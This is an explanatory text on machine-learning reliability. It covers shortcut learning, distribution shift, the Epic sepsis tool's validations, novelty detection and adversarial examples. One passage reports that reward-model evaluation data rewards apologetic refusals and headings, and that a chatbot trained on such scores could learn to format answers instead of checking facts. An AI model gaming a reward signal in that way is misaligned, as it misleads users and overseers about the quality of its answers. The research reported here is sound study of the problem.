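Another objection is that people's futures are hard to predict. Epic, a US hospital software company, released a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Hundreds of hospitals used the tool before a 2021 study found an AUC of 0.63. Epic later stopped selling the same version to all hospitals.

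Appeals matter most when a system makes serious mistakes. According to Wang and colleagues, a Dutch algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often because of incorrect data, and the parents had no way to challenge the decisions. Some owed hundreds of thousands of euros as a result. The prime minister and his cabinet resigned over the scandal. A more accurate model would have accused fewer innocent parents, but any it did accuse would still have needed a way to correct the data.

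### The case for statistical rules

People also make bad predictions, and research comparing their predictions with those of statistical rules mostly favours the rules. Recht traces this work to the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 1,000 men who came before the Illinois parole board. Burgess gave each man one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. The score was correct for 86 per cent of the men it rated unlikely to break parole, compared with 85 and 80 per cent for two prison psychiatrists. For men rated likely to break parole, the figures were 51 per cent for the score and 30 and 51 per cent for the psychiatrists. The score did about as well as the better psychiatrist on each measure, and it gave a prediction for every man, whereas the psychiatrists classed some as uncertain.

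The psychologist Paul Meehl found the same tendency in about a dozen other studies for a 1954 book. Two later reviews combined many more comparisons:

| Review | Predictions compared | Rule better | About equal | People better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues, 2000 | 136 | 46% | 48% | under 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 2006 | 48 | 52% | 38% | 10% |

Recht thinks the results are almost inevitable given how these studies evaluate predictions. The studies give the person and the rule the same data, allow only a few possible outcomes, and judge both by their average success. Under those conditions, the best prediction depends only on how often each outcome occurs among people with the same data, and a rule can calculate these frequencies better than a person can.

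A person may still know a relevant fact that the rule does not include. Meehl's example is a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Meehl accepted that people can notice such exceptions, but wanted to check how often they were right when they overrode the rule. Recht adds that rules become outdated as populations change, and that people affected by a decision care more about their own case than about the average.

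The two sides mostly answer different questions. The reviews show that rules usually predict at least as well as people, while Wang and colleagues ask whether acting on the predictions achieves what the decision-maker wants. They accept that human judgment is inconsistent, costly and biased, and they cite research in which simple formulas that people can work out by hand were essentially as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks. The success of statistical rules therefore supports giving nurses a risk score, but not choosing a model that nobody can understand. To justify using the alert, the hospital would also need evidence that it reduces harm to patients.

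### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Many organisations keep a person in charge of the final decision, hoping to combine the consistency of a model with human judgment. Obermeyer and colleagues were able to test how much this helped, because doctors reviewed the care-management algorithm's suggestions before enrolling patients. The researchers compared actual enrolment with four simulated ways of filling the same number of places:

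| How patients were chosen | Share of Black patients |
|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Highest predicted costs overall | 17.2% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions overall | 29.2% |

The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. Even that may be an overestimate, since chance could easily explain the difference between 19.2 and 18.3 per cent (p = 0.83). The comparison also tests the doctors' judgment only indirectly, because administrative rules affected who could enrol. These decisions date from 2013 to 2015, and doctors may respond differently to newer tools. Still, changing the label had a much larger effect than the doctors' review.

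The hospital prompted doctors to consider only patients above the 55th percentile, so the review also could not catch sick patients with lower scores. An infection alert has the same weakness if nurses check only the patients it flags. They may catch false alarms, but to find missed infections, the hospital would also have to examine some patients the alert did not flag.

Frequent false alarms can make reviewers less careful. With a threshold of 5 per cent, about 19 out of 20 patients just above it will be well, even if the alert works perfectly. *Planning for Mistakes* warns that people who receive too many prompts start to ignore them or approve them without thinking. Recht adds that people who rely heavily on such tools can lose their expertise. A threshold that seems best in theory may therefore be too low if nurses stop responding, so the hospital should measure how nurses respond to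 alerts before choosing one.

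## Shortcuts: patterns that predict for the wrong reason

The infection alert fitted to four patients had two inputs, fever and raised lactate. Suppose the records also show which of two monitors each patient had, and both ill patients happened to have the newer one:

| Fever | Raised lactate | New monitor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | ill |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | well |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | ill |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | well |

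The monitor's column is identical to lactate's, so the two inputs always have the same slope, and the first step raises both weights to 0.25. After many more steps, the model could have a weight of 5 for each, a bias of −5 and almost no weight for fever. It would then score the ill patients 0.993 and the well patients 0.007, the same as the earlier model with a lactate weight of 10.

The two models differ only on patients whose lactate and monitor disagree, and the records contain no such patients:

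| New patient | Lactate only | Lactate and monitor | Lactate and monitor, with the monitor coded 0 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised lactate, old monitor | 0.993 | 0.5 | 0.047 |
| Normal lactate, new monitor | 0.007 | 0.5 | 0.953 |

The last column shows what happens if somebody records the new monitor as 2 instead of 1. This doubles its slope, so its weight grows twice as fast, and the model then multiplies that weight by 2 when it makes a prediction. The monitor therefore counts four times as much as lactate. With an alarm threshold of 5 per cent, the alert does not go off for a patient who has the sign of illness but an old monitor.

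The link between the monitor and illness is a spurious correlation, a pattern in the data that does not come from what makes the answer correct. A model that relies on it has learned a shortcut. Some researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums.

### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

*Shortcut learning in deep neural networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) brought together many such failures. Some of the best-known examples come from image recognition. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) mentions a model that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture and another that recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

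The same fault is more dangerous in medicine. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues studied networks that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, using about 158,000 images from three US hospital systems. About a third of the images from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network trained on images from both had an AUC of 0.93 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.82 on images from Indiana. Sorting the X-rays from the first two places by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.86. A network can likewise use markings and other details that differ between hospitals to identify where an X-ray was taken, and predict pneumonia from that.

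Alex DeGrave and colleagues reported a similar problem in 2021 with models for detecting COVID-19. The X-rays of infected and uninfected people in the training data came from different sources, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. Among other details, the models used the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. The models' AUC was about 0.99 on new images from the same sources but below 0.8 on images from elsewhere.

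### Why the easier cue wins

Larger data sets usually contain some cases that contradict a shortcut, such as an ill patient with an old monitor, but networks often rely on the shortcut anyway. Researchers attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple features during training and neglect complex ones that are just as predictive.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that training prioritizes a shortcut in a small network with one hidden layer. The correct answer is "yes" when exactly one of two signs is present. Each sign is equally common among the "yes" and "no" cases, so the network has to combine them. A third input, the accidental cue, matches the answer in nearly every case. The remaining inputs are random.

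Early in training, the network's sensitivities to the cue and to the true pattern each grow by a roughly constant factor at each step. Sensitivity to the cue starts much higher because the cue correlates with the answer by itself. The network can soon use the cue to answer most cases correctly and confidently, which shrinks their errors. Since the size of an update depends on the error, these cases then hardly change the parameters, even though they also contain the true pattern. Only the few cases that contradict the cue still have large errors.

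As the number of inputs increases, the network's accuracy approaches 100 per cent where the cue is right and 0 per cent where it is wrong. This happens even when the network gets about as much training as it would need to learn the true pattern without the cue. The proof requires the share of cases where the cue is wrong to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. In simulations where this share was fixed and large enough, some units eventually learned the true pattern, while others kept relying on the cue.

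A simplified calculation for a single unit shows how much the contradicting cases matter. If λ (lambda) is their share, the cue stops growing when the model's confidence in it matches how often it is right. The true pattern then grows at the rate R:

g = ln((1 − λ) / λ)

R = 2λ(1 − λ)g

time for the true pattern to catch up = ln(√g / s) / R

If s, the true pattern's strength at that point, is 0.01, catching up takes about 13 units of time when 10 per cent of cases contradict the cue, 59 when 1 per cent do and 404 when 0.1 per cent do. Engineers who stop training when ordinary accuracy levels off may therefore stop long before the network learns the true pattern.

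Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) reach a more hopeful result from different assumptions. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, they assume that a network already contains one part that detects the true feature and another that detects the shortcut. In their analysis, computing each update from the whole data set favours the shortcut, while using small random batches favours the true feature. When they trained networks on coloured digits, the networks learned the colour first and the digit later, and smaller batches reduced their reliance on colour. These results don't contradict LaBonte and Muthukumar's theory, which uses large random batches and a network that starts without either feature. Neither theory describes a large modern network.

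A shortcut can also affect how a network processes the rest of an image. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, studied four image-recognition designs, using cues such as a digit that was blended into the corner of a picture and usually matched the picture's class. They trained pairs of networks that shared some layers. One network in each pair learned from images where the cue didn't predict the class, and the other trained its remaining layers on images where it did. They could then estimate how much each block of layers contributed to errors on ordinary images.

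Multiple blocks of the network contributed to the shortcut. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the misleading cue, and later layers mostly by losing features the network needed for ordinary images. This makes repair harder, because an engineer who changes only the final layer cannot use information that the layers before it have discarded.

### Shortcuts in language

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for shortcuts in BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that are small by current standards. They trained the models to read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. Sentence pairs that share many words also tend to be labeled "implies", although "the nurse called the surgeon" does not imply "the surgeon called the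 nurse".

The researchers had a large language model propose patterns of this kind, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. They kept ten patterns that predicted a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then rewrote examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct answer, and the researchers measured how the classifier's probabilities changed. Of the 100 rewritten examples they checked, 94 had the same correct answer as before.

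BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. One pattern raised the odds of a contradiction about tenfold, but neither model relied on it, so a strong correlation in the data is not enough to show that a model uses it. The rewriting often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect of each pattern is an upper limit on its actual effect.

RoBERTa was pretrained more extensively than BERT, which helped with some shortcuts but not others. On a test designed so that shared words mislead, BERT was right in 52 per cent of cases and RoBERTa in 74 per cent, where guessing gives 50 per cent. When trained to detect toxic comments, both models learned to associate certain demographic identities with toxicity. BERT's accuracy was 93 per cent overall, but when comments were grouped by whether they were toxic and which identity they mentioned, its accuracy on the worst group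 was 59 per cent. RoBERTa's accuracy on its worst group was slightly lower, at 56 per cent.

The evidence for large language models is less direct. Li and colleagues cite 2024 research that found these models also exploit shortcuts in particular data sets. Ravuru and Srivastava searched for shortcuts in a collection of responses used to evaluate reward models. In the safety questions, an apologetic refusal almost perfectly predicted which response counted as better. A teacher-like opening was predictive in mathematics, as were formatted headings for factual questions. The researchers found these shortcuts in the data and did not test whether any reward model had learned them. If one did, a chatbot trained on its scores could learn to write headings instead of checking facts.

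### Finding a shortcut

An ordinary test set can hide a shortcut because it usually contains the same correlation as the training data. Suppose a hospital tests two alerts on 1,000 patients. One uses only the monitor, and the other uses only lactate, which is right for 95 per cent of patients in every group:

| Group | Patients | Accuracy of monitor alert | Accuracy of lactate alert |
|---|---|---|---|
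| Ill, new monitor | 490 | 100% | 95% |
| Well, old monitor | 490 | 100% | 95% |
| Ill, old monitor | 10 | 0% | 95% |
| Well, new monitor | 10 | 0% | 95% |

The monitor alert has the higher overall accuracy, 98 per cent against 95. But its average group accuracy, which counts all four groups equally, is 50 per cent, and its worst-group accuracy is zero.

Researchers create such groups by changing the background of an image. In Waterbirds, a standard data set, 95 per cent of the water birds in the training images appear over water and 95 per cent of the land birds over land. Testing the model on the other combinations shows whether it recognises the bird or the background. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for classifiers trained on smaller and smaller random samples of these images. Average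 accuracy stayed high even for very small samples, while worst-group accuracy fell substantially.

Group tests work only for cues that somebody already suspects. Counterfactual images can reveal others. To make one, software searches for a small, realistic change to an image that reverses the model's decision, and a person then examines what changed. Delzer and Bender trained a model to recognise smiles in photographs with a watermark that was usually bolder on smiling faces. The software sometimes turned "not smiling" into "smiling" by changing the mouth, but sometimes it only made the watermark bolder.

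Heatmaps are another way to look for shortcuts. One common method divides the model's output among the units that contributed to it, layer by layer, until each pixel has a share. For the alert with the monitor coded 0 or 2, an ill patient's inputs add 10 to the sum, 2 from lactate and 8 from the monitor. In the smile model, heatmaps highlighted the watermark.

Checking thousands of heatmaps by hand is impractical, so a method called SpRAy sorts them into clusters of similar ones. Delzer and Bender found it reliable only on simple synthetic pictures of coloured squares. On a version of the smile data, only 20 per cent of the images it placed in one rare group belonged there. On tissue samples from two hospitals, it picked out images with a black bar instead of the colour difference the researchers were looking for. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so they had to draw the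 clusters by hand. They already knew which cue to look for, whereas a hospital searching for an unknown shortcut would not.

### Repairing a model

If the data is a table of records, a hospital can remove the shortcut by deleting the monitor column, unless other columns reveal the same information. An X-ray model receives the whole image, so engineers have to reduce its reliance on the cue in some other way.

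Reweighting makes rare groups count more in training. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) gives extra weight to groups with a high loss, so relying on the monitor is no longer an easy way to reduce the total loss. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of examples from every group. It assumes that earlier layers have learned the true feature and that the last layer gives it too little weight.

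Other methods use explanation tools. P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's activations that represents the cue and removes it. RR-ClArC keeps the direction but penalises the model for responding to it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates images that reverse the model's decision and asks a teacher, ideally a human expert, whether the correct answer really changed. If it did not, CFKD adds the image to the training data with its original label.

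Delzer and Bender compared these five methods on data sets that mostly had 800 training images, with only eight in each rare group. The table shows average group accuracy, in per cent, when researchers supplied the true group labels to every method except CFKD, which does not need them. In the first three rows, 98 per cent of the images in each class had the matching cue.

| Task and misleading cue | Before repair | Group DRO | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
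|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background | 51.1 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smile; watermark | 51.3 | 56.3 | 57.5 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colouring | 55.3 | 72.6 | 63.2 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Cancer in tissue; colouring linked to one class only | 75.4 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Maturity of an ovarian follicle; size | 72.5 | 79.2 | 82.7 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

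Before repair, the first cancer model scored 99 per cent on validation images that contained the same correlation. Most methods helped, and CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine settings. But on the second cancer task CFKD brought no improvement, and accuracy for the worst group fell from 42 to 36 per cent.

The comparison favours CFKD in some respects. Its teacher was a model trained on balanced data, which a hospital with a biased data set would not have, although a pathologist could fill that role. Bender also helped develop CFKD. DFR had to reuse images from the original training set, against its developers' advice. The models usually classified these images correctly already, so the errors were close to zero and retraining changed little. DFR did much better on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group instead of eight.

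The shortage of rare cases also made it hard to choose among repaired models. Each rare group usually had only two validation images, so classifying one more correctly raised the group's measured accuracy by 50 percentage points. With group labels from SpRAy, RR-ClArC made the follicle model worse than before repair, at 68.8 per cent.

More data can help, but no method is best for every task. On Ravuru and Srivastava's toxicity task, which used about 269,000 comments, DFR raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59 to 72 per cent and lowered its overall accuracy by less than two percentage points. On the sentence pairs, DFR did no better than ordinary training. Another method, which gives less weight to examples that a simple model can already answer using only shortcuts, raised BERT's score on the shared-words test from 52 to 65 per cent. Dharmasiri and colleagues found that training on the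 most difficult examples could weaken the correlation in the data but did not reliably improve results for the worst group.

Invariant learning instead looks for features whose relationship to the answer stays the same across several environments, such as hospitals. Suppose the new monitor accompanies illness in 98 per cent of cases on one ward and 60 per cent on another, while lactate is equally informative on both. The best weight for the monitor then differs between the wards, so a method that requires the same weights to work on both will favour lactate. The method depends on this difference, so it would not help if every ward assigned monitors in the same way. Delzer and Bender describe these methods but did not test them. They also note that earlier comparisons of repair methods had mixed results, with ordinary training sometimes matching or beating the leading repair methods.

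### When a predictive cue is good enough

A cue that predicts illness can be useful, whatever the reason it does so. If nurses give newer monitors to patients they are worried about, a monitor's age is evidence of the nurses' judgment, and ignoring it wastes that evidence. Similarly, a patient at a hospital where a third of X-rays show pneumonia is more likely to have pneumonia than a patient at one where 1 per cent do. Using such cues is legitimate as long as the correlation lasts, and it can make predictions more accurate.

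People can end the correlation without knowing that a model depends on it. If the hospital replaces all its old monitors, the alert with equal weights for lactate and the monitor will give every healthy patient a risk of 0.5 instead of 0.007. With a 5 per cent threshold, it will sound for the whole ward. The hospital's choice of equipment does not affect the relationship between lactate and illness.

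Even a lasting correlation can produce errors that always affect the same kind of case. Among the 1,507 ovarian follicles in Delzer and Bender's data, mature ones are usually larger, and that is unlikely to change. Judging by size alone would classify 82 per cent correctly, but experts judge maturity by the layers of cells instead. The unrepaired network classified 84.5 per cent of its test images correctly, but only 48 per cent of those in its worst group. That accuracy may be acceptable for estimating how many follicles in a large sample are mature, but not for a decision about a single follicle.

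Some obvious cues are not shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava applied their test to film reviews, where certain words strongly predict whether a review is favourable. They rewrote reviews to remove those words while keeping the opinion. None of the 13 patterns they could test had a significant effect on BERT's predictions, which suggests that the model was responding to the opinion and not just to particular words. The result comes from a single training run on each of two data sets. A hospital could use the same kind of test to check whether patients with the same lactate but different monitors get different scores.

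## Inputs unlike the training data, by chance or by design

An infection alert that relies on lactate, a real sign of illness, can still perform poorly when the hospital installs it on another ward. The guarantee from a held-back test set covers only new cases from the same distribution, and the National Academies note that the distribution inevitably changes in real applications.

### Three ways a distribution can change

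There are two ways to split a distribution into parts. P(x) is how often an input x occurs, and P(y | x) is how often the correct answer is y among cases with that input. Alternatively, P(y) is how common an answer is overall, and P(x | y) is how often x occurs among cases with that answer. Either pair gives the share of cases with both x and y:

P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Researchers name distribution shifts after the part that changes:

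| Type of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs | The risk for a given input | The alert moves to a ward with older patients |
| Label shift | How common each answer is | The signs that ill and well patients show | Infections become more common in winter |
| Concept shift | The risk for a given input | Possibly the inputs themselves | Doctors adopt a broader definition of serious infection |

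Covariate shift does harm when a model is more accurate on some inputs than on others. Suppose an alert is wrong for 2 per cent of patients under 70 and 10 per cent of older ones. If 90 per cent of patients on a ward are under 70, the overall error rate is 2.8 per cent. On a ward where only 20 per cent are under 70, it is 8.4 per cent, although neither the alert nor the illness has changed. According to the National Academies, this often happens when developers train a medical imaging system at a university hospital and install it at one with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas.

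A gap in the training data has a similar effect. A network that learned stop signs from clear photographs has difficulty recognizing them in harsh conditions, and a robot can become much worse at grasping objects when engineers change the shape of its gripper. Developers sometimes fill such gaps with simulated data, especially for rare and dangerous events, but the simulation also differs from the real world.

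Concept shift is the hardest to notice. A hospital can tell from the alert's inputs that its patients are older. But if doctors change what they count as an infection, the inputs may look the same as before, and only the outcomes of new patients reveal the problem, after the alert has made its decisions. Real changes also tend to happen together. A bad winter, for example, may bring older patients, more infections and a new virus.

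### The same alert where illness is rarer

Label shift can make an alert look broken when it is working as well as ever. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients for whom the alert sounds, and specificity is the share of well patients for whom it stays silent. The table shows what an alert with 80 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity does for 1,000 patients on two wards:

| | Ward where 10% are ill | Ward where 2% are ill |
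|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 80 | 16 |
| Well patients | 900 | 980 |
| False alarms | 45 | 49 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 64% | 25% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly everyone on both wards is well. The number of correct alarms falls to a fifth. In general, if r is the share of patients who are ill:

share of alarms that are right = (r × sensitivity) / (r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity))

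The risk scores are also too high on the second ward, because the model learned them where illness was more common. If only the share of ill patients has changed, engineers can correct the scores without retraining the model. They convert each score p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiply by the new odds of illness divided by the old ones, and convert the result back to a probability. Here the multiplier is (2/98) / (10/90), or about 0.18. A score of 20 per cent (odds of 0.25) becomes odds of 0.046, or a risk of about 4.4 per cent. With an alert threshold of 5 per cent, the correction prevents an alert for this patient.

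The correction works only if ill patients show the same signs on both wards. If infections on the second ward are milder or at an earlier stage, the alert's sensitivity will also fall, and multiplying the odds will not restore it.

### An alert tested in new hospitals

Epic advertised an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis tool, but an independent test found 0.63. The case shows how hard it can be to say why performance dropped. The tool's first version was a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and validated it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, so it did not lack examples.

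Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published the independent test in 2021. It covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre, about 7 per cent of which involved sepsis. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the tool flagged 18 per cent of stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only 12 per cent of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

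Much of the gap came from a difference in what counted as a correct answer. Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to those of US health agencies and excluded scores recorded after a doctor intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was not the clinically meaningful one.

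According to Jercich, Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and had not tuned the tool to the hospital. Epic also pointed out that the alert would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more patients, and it could not have raised the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. The point about tuning is stronger, because the results of a later version support it.

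A second Michigan study, of about 77,000 patients, examined the timing more closely. The university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) gives results equivalent to an AUC of 0.87 over the whole hospital stay, 0.62 before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The tool seems to have used tests and treatments as a shortcut, since they are signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis.

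Results also varied between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the first version at 11 sites and found an average AUC of 0.65. In one network of nine hospitals, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two lowest values came from the hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12 per cent of stays, which suggests that their patients were more complicated as well as more often ill. Patel and colleagues list differences between populations, changes over time and overfitting (learning chance features of the development data) among the possible causes, but their data cannot separate them.

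In 2022 Epic released a second version that hospitals can fine-tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it first. Epic's own figures for this version were 0.83 to 0.86. The last two columns of the table describe each alert when set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases:

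| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Alarm threshold (score out of 100) | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time the independent results matched the developer's. The new version outperformed the old one at every site. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites. The new version's accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

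MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a smaller share of its alarms were right than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. If its sepsis rate had matched Oregon's, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about half of its alarms would have been right. The table also shows why one hospital cannot copy another's settings. A threshold of 14 in Michigan caught the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory.

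Wong and colleagues point out several reasons for caution. They could not say how the tool performs without fine-tuning. The alerts were live, so they may have prompted doctors to order the tests used to define sepsis, which would inflate the measured accuracy. On Epic's advice, the researchers also left out patients who met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because the tool's scores are unreliable at that stage. At Michigan this excluded 30 per cent of sepsis cases. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

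In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of live alerts by running the second version silently in another group of hospitals. They scored one set of predictions against three accepted definitions of sepsis and obtained AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. The choice of definition therefore mattered almost as much as the choice of hospital did in the four-system study.

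The AUC also depends on the mix of patients. With the definition that gave 0.89 overall, it was only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. The overall figure also covers the many people who went home the same day, most of whom are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. A hospital with many short emergency visits can therefore report a high AUC even if the tool performs poorly on admitted patients. This may partly explain MetroHealth's result, since half of its visits lasted about five hours or less.

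### Why a model may not notice something new

If a model could recognise unfamiliar cases, it could pass them to a person. Researchers call recognising such cases novelty detection or out-of-distribution detection. For a table of records, engineers can catch some of them with simple checks, such as refusing to score a child when all the training patients were adults. Such checks don't work for images, because every pixel of an unfamiliar photograph has an ordinary brightness.

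Many detectors therefore look at the features that a network computes from its input and measure how far they are from those of the training examples. This works only if the network computes a feature that differs. Suppose an infection alert also receives each patient's potassium level, which hardly predicted infection in the records, so training left its weight near zero. The only feature the alert has learned is lactate, with an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A common measure of unfamiliarity is:

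distance = ((feature − average) / standard deviation)²

Twice the normal potassium level can be fatal, but a patient with that level and a lactate of 1.6 has a distance of 0.04, so the detector treats the patient as very ordinary.

The National Academies call deep learning systems "lazy" in the sense that a classifier learns only enough to tell its classes apart. It can therefore miss a new kind of object if the training task never required it to represent what makes that object different. Li, Lu and colleagues demonstrated this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), using a network trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. After training, they mixed in pictures of dogs. The network had never needed to distinguish dogs from cats, and their features overlapped heavily. A distance-based detector had an AUC of 0.537 at picking out the dogs, barely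 better than guessing.

Larger networks have the same weakness. Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and used their features to train a simple classifier to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The classifier learned from labelled examples of both, which a real detector cannot do because nobody knows in advance what the unfamiliar images will be. It still could not fully separate the harder sets, so the features did not contain the necessary information.

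Where the information did exist, a detector had no way to select the useful features. Keeping only the most useful ones raised the distance method's AUC by more than 10 points on average. But the best features for one set of unfamiliar images made the detector worse on others, so engineers would need to know which kind of unfamiliar images to expect.

Other detectors use the model's uncertainty and flag any input for which no label gets a high probability. Li and colleagues object that this measures uncertainty about which known label fits, not whether any of them does. A cat-dog classifier may give neither label a high probability for a blurred photograph of a cat, even though it was trained on cats, and may give "dog" a high probability for an aeroplane that happens to share a feature with dogs. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that such detectors work by responding to the absence of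 familiar features, not the presence of new ones. If so, they would tend to flag a half-hidden familiar object and miss a new object made of familiar parts.

Developers have tried several remedies, including training on examples of unfamiliar inputs and adding an extra "unseen" class. Li and colleagues argue that none of these removes the underlying mismatch. Models that estimate how probable each input is seem better suited to recognizing unfamiliar inputs, but earlier studies found that they can rate unfamiliar images as more probable than familiar ones.

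A detector's warnings are more often false when new things are rare, as on the ward where few patients are ill. If one road scene in 1,000 contains something new, only 1.6 per cent of the warnings from a detector with 80 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity are correct. A car that stopped at every warning would stop for about one scene in 20, nearly always needlessly, and would still fail to stop for a fifth of the scenes that contain something new.

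### Whether more data solves the problem

Collecting more varied data clearly helps, since dogs are no longer unfamiliar inputs for a model that has been trained on them. How much it helps depends on how many kinds of rare case there are and how common each one is. Suppose one road scene in 1,000 contains something unusual, and that there are 1,000 equally common kinds of unusual thing. A collection of a million scenes misses about 37 per cent of the kinds, and one of ten million misses practically none. If there are instead a million kinds, each a thousand times rarer, a collection of ten million scenes still misses 99 per cent of them.

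Engineers can estimate which situation they are in from the kinds of thing that appear in their data exactly once:

chance that a new case is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of cases

If 368 kinds appear once in a million scenes, about one new scene in 2,700 will contain a kind that isn't in the data. This estimate again assumes that the distribution stays the same, but even a very large collection of past scenes can't include vehicles that haven't been built yet.

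The sepsis results suggest that collecting the right data matters more than collecting a lot of it. Epic trained the first version on 405,000 encounters, but it was not reliable elsewhere. The second version did well in hospitals that had fine-tuned it on their own patients. Dutta and colleagues trained theirs on about 250,000 local encounters from early 2023 and found no decline in performance over several months of testing in 2024. But the second version also uses a more flexible kind of model and corrects earlier faults, such as the use of antibiotics as an input, so the improvement can't be credited to local data alone. Smaller hospitals may not have enough local data, since Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for local training.

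Recent evidence on novelty detection is less encouraging. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models and data sets do not fix the mismatch they describe. They consider whether a classifier can recognise that an input is unfamiliar, but not how accurately a larger model would label it. More data can therefore make unfamiliar inputs rarer without making the remaining ones easier to detect. The National Academies similarly note that current work trains on data as diverse as possible, but that nobody can guarantee the data will vary in every way a new object might. For systems in open-ended surroundings, they recommend that engineers continually gather examples of each new kind of object, retrain the model and adjust the software that acts on its output.

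### Changes chosen to mislead

Some inputs differ from the training data because somebody altered them on purpose. An adversarial example is an input changed, often too slightly for a person to notice, in a way that makes a model give the wrong answer. A model's average behaviour on ordinary photographs is little help in predicting these errors, as a calculation with a simple linear model shows.

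A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three values for each pixel, or 150,528 inputs in all. Each value usually has 256 possible levels, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest possible change is 1/255. If each input xⱼ changes by dⱼ, the model's sum z changes by:

change in z = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

The change is largest when every input moves in the direction that its weight favours, so that all the terms have the same sign. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, the total is:

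150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

A sum of −3 would rise to 2.9, and the model's probability would go from about 5 per cent to 95 per cent, even though no pixel value would change by more than the smallest possible step.

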